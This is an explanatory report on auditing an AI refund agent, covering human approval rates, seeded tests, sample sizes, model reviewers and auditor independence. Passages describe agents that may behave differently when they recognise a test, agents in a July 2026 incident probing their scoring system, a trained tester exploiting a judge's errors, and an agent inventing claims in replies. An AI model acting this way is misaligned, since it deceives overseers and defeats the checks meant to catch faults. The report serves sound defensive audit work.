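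The table compares three invented reviewers who each handle the 2,000 real requests, of which 20 are bad, and 30 seeded ones.

| Reviewer | Approval rate on real requests | Typical response time | Bad refunds paid | Seeded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every case perfectly | 99% | 4 minutes | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| Leaves each request open, then refuses 1% at random | 99% | 4 minutes | About 20 | Usually none |
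| Approves everything at once | 100% | 5 seconds | 20 | 0 of 30 |

IMDA's two indicators are identical for the perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random, so only the seeded requests separate them. These requests also separate less extreme reviewers, since one with the 13.6% catch rate would refuse about four of the 30 and one with the 89% rate would refuse about 27. Thirty requests are too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 75% from one who catches 85%, so the retailer should combine several months of results before comparing good reviewers.

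The seeded requests have to resemble real ones. The retailer can build them from bad refunds it discovered too late, changing the names and order numbers. Some should contain an obvious contradiction, such as a "lost" parcel with a delivery scan. Others should look sound until the approver opens the customer's history. Some should arrive near the end of a shift, because the testers at Anthropic performed much worse in long sessions.

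The retailer also needs a few valid requests that look suspicious, such as a second claim from a customer whose replacement lamp also broke. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues reported approval rates for both legitimate and unsafe requests. As the screens in their study gave more information, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, but approvals of legitimate ones also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

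The seeded cases must not lead to real payments. The payment system can hold a secret list of them and cancel each payment after the employee approves it. Internal audit should keep this list, because the head of customer service has an interest in good results. The log should identify the seeded cases after the month ends. Otherwise, an auditor who matches approvals to payments will waste time investigating up to 30 approvals that have no payment.

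Frequent tests distort what they measure. With 30 seeded requests, the share of bad requests rises from 1% to about 2.5%, and people may look harder when they find bad requests more often. In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, between 39% and 50% of the requests were bad, which is one reason to doubt that the catch rates would carry over to everyday work. The retailer also has little reason to add more cases, because the test takes about ten hours a month if each seeded case takes 15 minutes to prepare and four to decide.

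The retailer should tell its approvers that tests take place, without saying when. Secret tests would signal distrust, as Meyer and Rowan observed of inspection. Employees who know about the tests may also be more careful, since a bad refund they approve might be noticed. The retailer should respond to the results first by changing the workload or the screen. If all the approvers miss the same kind of case, the screen probably hides something they need, and punishing them would shift the blame in the way Green describes.

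### What better approval costs

If an hour of an employee's time costs $30, the 133 hours of careful review cost about $4,000 a month. The 20 bad requests total $7,000, so the check pays for itself only if the approver catches at least 57% of them. The check may save more than the value of the requests it catches, because customers who learn that nobody checks will probably submit more false claims.

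Improving the approval screen is the easiest place to start. The screen that worked best in the study by Hossain and colleagues repeated the user's original restriction, showed the exact action, stated its combined effect with earlier steps, and linked each claim to the recorded evidence. For a refund, it might read: "With this payment, the customer will have received $640 on four orders in 30 days." The software should take these facts from the log and the order database, because if the agent writes the summary, the approver is relying on the system she is supposed to check.

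Most of the improvement in the study came from providing more information. Organising the same information better reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Volunteers who used the screen also took about 17 seconds longer per decision than those with a conventional prompt, which would add nine hours a month for the retailer. The screen can display only the problems that its monitoring software detects, and in a separate test the software detected 89.2% of the violations.

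The other common remedies change how many decisions people make and how they make them. The table gives estimated hours for each remedy used alone, based on invented but plausible figures for the retailer.

| Remedy | Hours a month (133 now) | What the retailer gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer checkpoints: approval only above $400 | 33 | 1,500 refunds get no review |
| Reviewing plans: ten batches cover 300 refunds | 117 | One mistake can affect a whole batch |
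| Written reasons: one more minute per case | 167 | Customers wait longer, and employees may paste stock phrases |
| Automated triage: four minutes for 200 flagged cases, one minute for the rest | 43 | Bad cases that the software doesn't flag get little attention |
| A second reviewer for every case | 267 | Each reviewer may rely on the other |

**Fewer checkpoints** let the employee concentrate on the cases that matter most. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If the retailer raised its limit from $200 to $400 and 1,500 requests fell below the new limit, about 15 bad refunds would go out unreviewed. At an average of $280, these would cost $4,200, while the change would save 100 hours of work, or $3,000. The change would therefore lose money if the current review caught every bad refund, but at a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing those 1,500 requests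 prevents less than $600 of losses.

People who receive fewer approval requests don't necessarily make better decisions about them. In Yan's study, one group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or make the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and the rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action, mostly because the rule writers approved the overreach when asked. All the groups reported a high sense of control, so a survey of approvers' confidence would not have revealed the problem.

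**When reviewing plans**, people seem more willing to object. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests. This doesn't mean that they caught more danger, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach. IMDA notes that letting the person edit a plan may be more productive than asking for a yes or no. At the retailer, a plan might cover 30 customers whose parcels burned in the same van. The main rule forbids blanket approval, so the plan would have to list every order and amount, and the payment system would have to reject anything not on the list.

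**Written reasons** make it harder to approve a request without thinking, and IMDA suggests them for high-risk actions. The retailer should require a reason for approvals as well as refusals, because asking only for refusals would make approval even easier. A specific question, such as "Which record shows that the parcel was lost?", works better than an empty box because an auditor can compare the answer with the courier's data. A reviewer could fill an empty box by pasting "Checked, OK" 2,000 times. IMDA gives no measurements of how much written reasons help, so the retailer would have to measure this with its seeded tests.

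**Automated triage** can cut the work more than any remedy except a higher limit, but its value depends on what people do with the cases it selects. Yan tested a model that allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every action. False alarms could also undo the reduction in work. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for ordinary use, software would wrongly flag about eight of the retailer's 1,980 valid requests. At the 32% rate from the stress test by Ji and colleagues, it would flag more than 600.

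The retailer should keep requiring a named employee to approve every large refund, and use triage to decide how long she spends on each case. Triage invites omission errors, because she may treat the lack of a flag as proof that a case is sound. Some of the seeded requests should therefore arrive without a flag. The ICO describes how easily a human decision can become a formality in recruitment, where a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's application but reject another with a click because of a low automated score.

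**A second reviewer** helps less than it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In that case, two people who each caught 13.6% of bad requests would together catch about 25%, or five of the 20, for twice the reviewing time. But they see the same screen and tend to miss the same cases. Anthropic's results hint at this, since people refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Each reviewer may also assume the other is checking.

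The retailer's quarterly review of 400 cases takes less of a second employee's time, but with 1% of requests bad, it will include only about four bad ones. The seeded tests include enough bad requests to measure how well the approvers catch them. The retailer can change one thing at a time, starting with the screen and the caseload, and repeat the tests after each change. If the approvers still miss most of the seeded requests, the retailer should stop counting approval as a control, and lower the amount the agent can pay or have employees decide those refunds from the start.

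## Testing whether the controls work

An auditor can learn a lot about the refund agent's controls from their documentation, but only testing will show whether they stop bad refunds. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing public companies' financial controls, auditors test each control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control is designed effectively if it would achieve its objective when competent people operated it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so.

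The $200 rule can fail in its design or in its operation. The payment system adds up refunds separately for each order, so if the agent splits $300 across two orders, both payments can go through even though the code is working as designed. This is a design fault. If an administrator switched the check off during an outage and forgot to switch it back on, the design would be fine but the control would not be operating. An auditor who sees the system block 500 unapproved payments learns nothing about refunds split across orders.

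To test the design, the auditor can do a walkthrough, following one transaction from start to finish with the same documents and software as the staff. For a $300 refund, this would run from the customer's complaint to the payment processor's list. At each step, the auditor asks the people involved what they do and what happens when something goes wrong. To test operation, the auditor can ask staff, watch them work, inspect records or perform the control again independently. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest evidence, and does not consider asking sufficient on its own. For the refund agent, performing the control again would include attempting an unapproved payment in the test copy and deciding a sample of approved claims from scratch.

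Auditors can test rules in code fewer times than human decisions. If the payment system blocks one unapproved refund of $300, it will block the next one too, unless someone changes the code, its settings or the data it reads. The PCAOB therefore expects automated controls to carry less risk if the company's general IT controls are effective. The auditor can test each branch of the rule once or twice and then check who could change it. A model judge is also software, but it may give different verdicts on the same case, so the auditor should test it many times, as with human decisions.

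### One day or a whole period

A test payment on 31 March shows only that the check worked that day. If the retailer had repaired a faulty check on 18 March, the auditor could truthfully report that the control was effective at the end of the month, although nothing had protected the refunds paid in the first 17 days. An insurer that covers the whole month's losses needs to know whether the control was effective throughout the month.

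AS 2201 allows for conclusions about controls on a single date and over a period. The auditor's opinion on a company's controls applies to a single date, usually the end of the financial year. For that opinion, the auditor can skip testing a control that the company has replaced, as long as the new one has run long enough to test. But an auditor who wants to rely on the controls when judging the year's accounts may need to test the old control as well. Testing over a longer period or closer to the date of the conclusion gives more evidence. If the auditor tests in September and reports on December, the extra work depends on the length of the gap, the earlier results and what has changed since.

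An AI agent can change a lot in three months. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The retailer's log records the rule version and configuration for every refund, so the auditor can check whether either changed during the gap and retest only where it did.

### Deciding where to test most

The auditor can't test everything equally hard. Financial auditors plan their effort with the audit risk model, whose terms PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a favourable opinion on accounts that contain a serious misstatement. It depends on three other risks:

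audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how likely a serious error would be if there were no controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests miss it. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, but can reduce detection risk by testing more.

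For the retailer, a serious error might be a fault that affects more than 1% of cases. If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, the acceptable detection risk is 5% divided by the product of inherent risk and control risk. The figures below are invented.

| What could go wrong | Inherent risk | Control risk | Acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays large refunds without approval | 80% | 10%, because the payment system blocks them and test payments confirm it | 63% |
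| The employee approves large refunds for invalid claims | 80% | 80%, because she caught only one in five seeded requests | 8% |
| The agent pays smaller refunds for invalid claims | 80% | 100%, because nobody reviews them | 6% |
| The weekly complaint summary misleads managers | 10% | 50%, because a manager knows the complaints well | 100% |

The auditor should therefore spend most of the time checking whether customers deserved their refunds, and can skip the complaint summary. Without this calculation, an auditor might well concentrate on missing approvals, which are much easier to check. To justify the low control risk in the first row, the auditor also has to test the control. AS 1101 requires this whenever an auditor assesses control risk below the maximum in order to rely on a control.

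PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, further divides detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing total refunds with the value of goods returned to the warehouse, miss the error and the risk that tests of individual items miss it. In one of PCAOB's examples, inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50% and analytical procedures would miss the error 30% of the time. The tests of individual items can then have a 33% risk of missing it, since 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) is about 0.33.

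The PCAOB doesn't intend the model as a complete formula, and the percentages are judgements. Multiplying them also assumes the failures are independent. If the courier's system wrongly reports parcels as lost, the agent, the approving employee and an auditor who relies on the same tracking data will all make the same mistake. The real audit risk would then be much higher than the calculated one. The auditor can reduce this problem by using a different source, such as customers' signatures on delivery.

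### How US auditors moved to risk-based testing

US regulators made a similar change in 2007. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had required auditors to report on public companies' financial controls, and the PCAOB's first standard for this work, AS 2, contained detailed instructions. According to Compliance Week, many of them "drove overzealous auditing". The PCAOB replaced AS 2 with AS 5, which is now AS 2201.

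The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) gives the reasons for the change. The SEC, the US securities regulator, expected AS 5 to focus audits on the matters most important to internal control. Auditors no longer had to evaluate management's process for assessing its controls, and they could use what they had learned in earlier audits. At companies with several sites, they were to choose where to test based on risk instead of how much of the company the tests covered. They could also do less at smaller, simpler companies and rely more on other people's work.

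Some commenters thought that auditors should give an opinion on management's assessment, not on the controls themselves. The SEC disagreed, partly because reviewing only what management had done might not give the auditor enough assurance. Likewise, if the retailer's engineers report that they tested the $200 rule, an auditor who only confirms that the report exists has not tested the rule.

The SEC expected AS 5 to make audits more effective and more efficient, but two commenters told it that auditors had too little incentive to change their methods and that the PCAOB would have to adapt its inspections. The experts in Compliance Week did not expect excessive auditing to end immediately, because auditors still feared liability. The SEC's order and the Compliance Week article both date from before the standard became mandatory, so they show what the standard was meant to do, but not whether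 it lowered costs or improved audits.

Later evidence suggests that inspections do influence what auditors test. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms. It reports that AS 5 had dramatically altered the use of sampling in tests of controls. PCAOB inspectors had also focused on revenue, and one firm now required its auditors to test at least 25 individual revenue items in PCAOB audits. The survey did not measure whether audits had become cheaper or better.

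Two auditors using a checklist will do the same work, and an inspector can see whether they did it. Risk-based testing relies on an assessment that may be wrong or that the retailer may have influenced. The auditor can guard against this by spending some time on areas chosen at random. Under AS 2201, auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. For the refund agent, that could mean testing a weekend one year and the week after Christmas the next.

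### How many refunds to examine

Where the auditor has to examine individual cases, the required number follows from a short calculation. If a share p of refunds breaks a rule, one randomly chosen refund complies with probability 1 − p, and n of them all comply with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the deviation rate were p, the chance of seeing no deviation would be at most 5%:

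(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Deviation rate to rule out | Refunds to examine, if none deviates | Deviations a month at that rate, in 40,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 40 |

Dividing 3 by the deviation rate gives a quick approximation of the sample size needed. An auditor who finds no deviations in 299 refunds can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce a sample with no deviations at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

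Population size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the population. To rule out a rate of 0.1% among the 2,000 large refunds, which would be two deviations, the auditor would need to examine 1,553 of them, so it would be simpler to examine them all.

Replacing 0.05 in the same formula with the acceptable detection risk connects sample size to the audit risk model. To rule out a 1% deviation rate, the auditor would need 47 cases for missing approvals, 254 for invalid large refunds and 276 for invalid smaller ones. At four minutes a case, the last sample would take about 18 hours.

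These samples support the conclusion only if they contain no deviations. If the auditor finds one deviation in 59 refunds, they can rule out only rates above about 7.8%. To rule out rates above 5% with one deviation, they would have needed a sample of 93. A control with a true deviation rate of 0.5% would fail most of the time if the auditor required a clean sample of 299. Under AS 2315, refunds that the auditor can't test because of missing records ordinarily count as deviations, which makes a clean sample even less likely.

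### Why customary samples miss rare failures

Financial auditors usually examine far fewer items. In a PCAOB example, a sample of 60 with no deviations can support the conclusion that the deviation rate is no higher than 5%. If the sample has two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is unacceptable. Christensen and colleagues found that the large firms typically planned for no deviations, and that their stated policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 with no deviations rules out a 10% deviation rate with 90% confidence. But if the true rate is 1%, a sample of that size will have no deviations 80% of the time.

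These numbers are more reasonable in financial audits than they may seem. A payment without evidence of approval may still have been proper, so a 5% deviation rate usually means an error rate below 5% in the accounts. The auditor also gathers other evidence about the same accounts.

An agent can do serious harm at a much lower rate. If the refund agent sent one customer's bank details to another once in 10,000 complaints, it would do so about four times a month. A random sample of 59 conversations would contain none of these cases 99.4% of the time. The auditor would need to sample 29,956 conversations to rule out that rate by the formula, and should therefore not report a clean sample of 59 as evidence that the agent protects customers' data.

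Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. To check for leaked bank details, an auditor could search every outgoing message for account numbers and compare each number with the recipient's record. The auditor would then use sampling only for questions where a few undiscovered errors would be tolerable.

Firms also differ in how they respond to deviations. Two of the six said that auditors could double the sample and accept the control if they found no more deviations. Another typically did not expand the sample, because it expected to find more. Allowing a second sample weakens the test slightly. If a control fails 5% of the time, it has a 4.8% chance of passing with a clean sample of 59. If the auditor may draw another 59 after a single deviation, the chance rises to 5.6%.

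### When actions are not independent

The formula assumes that each case is a separate random draw. A random sample from March's full log meets this assumption well enough, even if all the deviations happened on one afternoon, because every refund had the same chance of selection. The assumption becomes a problem when the auditor selects cases in groups or uses the result to predict April.

An agent's deviations are likely to cluster because they often share a cause. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, for example, adding one statement about a small fine made some models far less compliant. If someone at the retailer adds a similarly harmful sentence to the agent's instructions on 20 March, an agent that had handled thousands of cases correctly could deviate in most of the relevant cases from then on.

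Say the auditor examines 300 refunds as 30 runs of ten consecutive payments. If refunds in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, ten of them provide less information than ten separate draws. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and r measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and r = 0.5, the 300 refunds provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. The auditor could rule out a deviation rate of about 5%, but not 1%.

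Repeated tests in the test copy have the same weakness. If the auditor submits the same polite complaint 299 times and the agent always follows the rule, the result applies to that complaint. It is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a customer who is angry, writes in another language or claims that a manager has already agreed. The auditor should use most of the runs for different situations and repeat each one only enough to see whether the answer varies.

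### Checking every action

For structural rules, the auditor usually doesn't need a sample. A short program can compare all 2,000 large refunds with their approvals in seconds, and checking all 40,000 refunds for split payments takes little longer. This removes the risk that a sample would miss the deviations.

AS 2315 warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss an error, for example because the procedure doesn't suit the objective. A program that matches refunds to approvals by order number alone might count one approval for two refunds on the same order. The auditor can catch such flaws in the program by adding 20 known violations of different kinds to a copy of the log and confirming that the program finds them all. The log also has to be complete, so the auditor first matches it to the processor's list.

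Many policies can be checked with fixed rules. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies, 16 of which could be checked this way. The other four required interpreting the conversation, for instance to decide whether the agent had obtained the customer's explicit confirmation.

A program finds only violations of the rules written into it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted six kinds of fault into runs of a simulated customer-service desk that pays refunds. A program with eight rules caught every fault of four kinds, including refunds of the wrong amount and refunds without an eligibility check. It caught no faults of the other two kinds, because no rule covered them. Mohammadi later added a ninth rule requiring a fixed order of steps. This rule caught all 50 faults of one of the missed kinds, but it also flagged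 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original program had passed. An auditor who adds a rule after finding a fault should test the rule on ordinary cases before counting the runs it flags as violations.

### What an automated reviewer would flag

Code cannot judge whether 38,000 smaller refunds were justified, and people would need more than 2,500 hours a month to review them. The auditor could have a language model read every case and flag the suspicious ones. How useful its flags are depends heavily on how rare violations are.

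Suppose 40 of the agent's 40,000 refunds in a month break a judgement rule. The reviewer detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant refunds. It will flag 36 of the 40 violations and about 400 of the 39,960 compliant refunds, so only about 8% of the flagged refunds are violations. Someone who reported all 436 as violations would be reporting about eleven times the true number.

| Violations detected | False alarms | Cases flagged | Real violations among them | Hours to check, at four minutes each |
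|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4,032 | 36 (0.9%) | 269 |
| 90% | 1% | 436 | 36 (8%) | 29 |
| 99% | 1% | 439 | 40 (9%) | 29 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 76 | 36 (47%) | 5 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% barely changes the share of flags that are real, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises it to almost half. Even when only 8% of flags are real, the reviewer is useful because it lets a person find 36 violations in 29 hours. A random sample as large as the flagged set would be expected to contain less than one.

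An auditor can't tell from the flagged cases how many violations the reviewer missed. In this example, the reviewer missed four violations among 39,564 unflagged refunds, far too few to find by sampling. The auditor can instead estimate the detection rate by planting known violations in a copy of the cases. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100, its true rate for violations of that kind probably lies between 82% and 95%.

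### How accurate model reviewers have been

Mohammadi's test shows how misleading a detection rate alone can be. It used 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one inserted fault.

| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with eight rules | 67% | 0% |
| Model that read only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| The same model, reading and checking every step | 86% | 0% |
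| A smaller model, reading and checking every step | 99% | 100% |

The smaller model has the highest detection rate because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Mohammadi revealed this by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from. For four kinds of fault, the final reply was identical in both runs, so the model that read only the reply could not tell them apart. It flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the kind, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often. At the retailer, a reviewer with the reply-only model's overall rates would flag about 13,200 refunds to catch about 25 of the 40 violations.

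The step-checking model looks much better, but 100 correct runs are too few to establish its false alarm rate. It raised no false alarms in those runs, yet its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms a month for the retailer. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 correct runs, by the same calculation as for the refunds.

This model also often missed faults in which the agent followed the procedure but added an invented statement to its reply, such as that it had cancelled the customer's subscription. The model caught one of the four invented statements every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. Taking a majority vote over three attempts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because in most misses, none of the three attempts flagged the run. The auditor would do better to add a separate check of the reply than to repeat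 the review.

Both models were small enough to run on a single workstation, and the leading models may be more accurate. But other studies also give reason to test a model reviewer before trusting it. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 208 cases under the four policies that required interpretation. The two agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.985), but the model judge matched their shared verdict in only 39.6% of cases. Every time the judge reported that the agent had acted without explicit confirmation, it was wrong. Both labellers were co-authors, but bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

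The same study shows why nobody should optimise a system against the auditor's reviewing model. Mishra and colleagues trained a language model to pose as a customer and provoke violations, and rewarded it partly on the judge's verdicts. In one version, reported violations of the confirmation policy rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed rule later confirmed none of them. A retailer that adjusts its agent until the auditor's model stops reporting violations could likewise produce an agent that exploits the model's mistakes.

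*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on 931 runs by agents that operate mobile phones. No method was consistently best, and accuracy depended substantially on both the method and the underlying model. The retailer therefore can't choose a reviewer from a general ranking and has to test candidates on its own refunds.

Even the wording of the policy can change the verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewriting a policy without altering its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation that occurred anyway. Between 18% and 43% of all reversals under such rewrites concerned unambiguous cases, and the problem persisted with a more advanced model. The auditor can test for this by giving the reviewer three equivalent versions of a criterion and sending a person the cases where its verdicts differ.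 The auditor should then keep the final wording fixed, since otherwise an apparent improvement from one quarter to the next might come from an edited prompt.

### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

A test of the agent is useful only if the agent behaves the same way with real customers. It may behave differently if the test cases are unlike real ones or if the model recognises the test. For example, a test order might have the number 00001, a customer called "Test User" and no purchase history. An agent that has learned to be more careful with orders like this would pass the test but could still break the rule with a real customer.

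Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing assistant in an ordinary-looking office chat to avoid behaviour that a model shows only when it detects a test. This precaution doesn't prove that the models believed the chat was real. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI provides more direct evidence that agents can notice a test, because their interest in the scoring system shows that many of them knew something was scoring them. But they were working on security exercises, which are easier to recognise as tests than a complaint about a lamp, so the incident doesn't indicate how often a refund agent would notice.

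The auditor can investigate this by comparing how often the agent attempts forbidden refunds in the two settings, since the payment system records every payment it blocks in both. The auditor could take 1,000 real requests from the log, change the names and order numbers, and run them through the test copy. If the agent attempted 12 forbidden payments with the real requests but two with the altered ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Before attributing the difference to the model, the auditor should check that the test copy has the same instructions, tools and customer histories.

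A second experiment can isolate the effect of the agent recognizing a test. The auditor runs each case twice, once with realistic details and once with an obvious sign of a test, such as a customer named "Audit Sample". If the agent breaks the rule more often in the realistic version, it is probably responding to the sign. The agent's written reasoning may also mention a suspected test, but the lack of such a mention is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one. The safest comparison places a few invented complaints among the live ones, with the payment system set to cancel any resulting refund.

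Whether the agent recognises a test matters less for some controls than for others. The code that enforces the $200 rule doesn't interpret the situation, so a test payment is good evidence that the rule works, as long as the live system runs the same version. For controls that depend on the model's judgement, the auditor should give more weight to the log of real refunds than to results from the test copy.

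Tests can also miss faults because they never reach them. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, when fixed rules scored all the results, a fixed script of test conversations exposed violations of only one of the 20 policies, while the best trained testers exposed 11. But more than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, and it hardly ever booked a flight, so the absence of violations at the booking stage revealed little about the booking rules. For each control, the auditor should report how many tests reached it. If the agent requested a payment in only five of 300 test conversations, the payment rule was tested five times.

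Reviewers, too, may perform worse on real faults than on planted ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the customer-service desk, the program with eight rules flagged 13 of the 60 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking reviewer caught six of those 13, but 44 of the 50 early stops Mohammadi had planted. The planted versions ended with a holding message, while in the seven real cases the reviewer missed, the agent's reply read as if it had solved the problem. The auditor should therefore base planted violations on faults that have occurred in the retailer's own refunds, and add more as people discover new faults.

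## Choosing the auditor and the auditor's access

Two auditors could run the same tests on the refund agent and report different results if one would lose a client by reporting a fault. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to get an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The test included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants moved to the new system and the others stayed with the old one.

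The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

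Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues call that system "largely corrupted". Under the new one, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution. Research on auditing rarely shows that changing an audit improved what the audit was supposed to protect.

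In Gujarat, suspiciously many results fell just within a limit, and an insurer could look for the same pattern in the retailer's audits. Suppose the retailer passes its quarterly review if an auditor finds at most three wrong decisions among 400, and the auditor reports exactly three in six of the last eight quarters. If the auditor counts honestly, the chance of finding exactly three in any one quarter is at most about 22%, whatever the true error rate, so the chance of that happening in six or more of eight quarters is at most about 0.2%. The insurer would have good reason to ask a second auditor to repeat the work.

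The experiment has limits as a guide to auditing AI. The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the flat fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus. A regulator that copied only one of them might see much less improvement. The auditors were also comparing a physical quantity with a number, and a technician can repeat that measurement. Compliance with the rule about prior approval for large refunds can be rechecked in a similar way. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a photograph shows a cracked lamp, so repeating that check is a less reliable way to tell dishonesty from honest disagreement.

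Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed much the same measurements. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few people can evaluate those models, so a randomly chosen auditor might lack the skills or have worked for a competitor. The Gujarat system would probably work better for the many ordinary companies that run refund agents, because checking approvals against payments is similar work at each one.

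### What else changes an auditor's findings

Large brands often send auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

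Nobody assigned these audits at random, so some of the differences may come from the factories. For example, a team may find less on its second visit because the supplier fixed the faults from the first. The training result is harder to explain that way, since sending a less skilled team doesn't improve a factory. The payment result is in the same direction as the Gujarat experiment's, but comes from a different industry and many more countries.

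These findings give the retailer's insurer a reason to ask about the individual auditors as well as their firm. They also support changing the team from time to time. But a new team might need 40 hours of a 120-hour audit to learn how the payment system, the approval queue and the log fit together. Replacing half the team every two years would bring in a fresh perspective and lose less of that knowledge.

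### Four kinds of auditor

The retailer could use its own internal auditor, hire an outside firm, let an evaluator from another organisation work inside the company (an embedded evaluator), or be subject to a government inspector. The yearly costs below are invented but plausible for the refund agent.

| | Independence | Knowledge | Access | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Weak towards outsiders, since the retailer can dismiss them | Knows the company well, may know little about AI | Broad and immediate | $14,400, for 20 hours a month at $60 |
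| Paid outside firm | Moderate, since it wants to keep the client | Has seen other companies' faults, but must learn this one | Whatever the contract grants | $24,000, for 120 hours at $200 |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on who employs and pays them | Deep, and grows with time | Continuous, but by the company's permission | $360,000, for 1,800 hours at $200 |
| Public inspector | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Varies with the agency's budget | Can have legal powers | Mainly staff time |

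An internal auditor is the natural choice to run the monthly seeded tests, and should report to the board rather than to the head of customer service. An insurer still has limited reason to trust a conclusion from someone the retailer employs. But an outside firm can repeat a few of the tests and rely on the others if the results match.

An embedded evaluator can notice things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss, such as a safeguard that engineers switch off for one weekend. METR's investigators came to OpenAI only after the July 2026 incident, and an evaluator already working there might have known which records existed. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see problems as the staff do. The finding that audit teams report fewer violations at suppliers they have visited before is consistent with this.

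Embedded evaluators also depend on the company for practical help. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that METR's investigation relied on OpenAI's free computing credits and on a model from the model family that took part in the attack. Investigators with no other way to read such long transcripts can't easily refuse this help, but a company could end such an inquiry by withdrawing the credits. An organisation that sends embedded evaluators should therefore pay for its own computing where it can, limit how long each evaluator stays, and have the right to report concerns outside the company.

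A full-time evaluator for the refund agent would cost more than four times the $84,000 a year that the company would lose by approving all 20 bad requests each month. An evaluator may be worth the cost at a company where one missed fault could lead to hundreds of agents attacking another business.

A public inspector doesn't need the company's goodwill or money. The Associated Press (AP) cites the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. The federal centre that evaluates AI models is in a much weaker position. The AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also lacked a permanent head for months and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the AP that staff now report informally to the White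 House, which critics fear could lead officials to alter or mute findings. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money.

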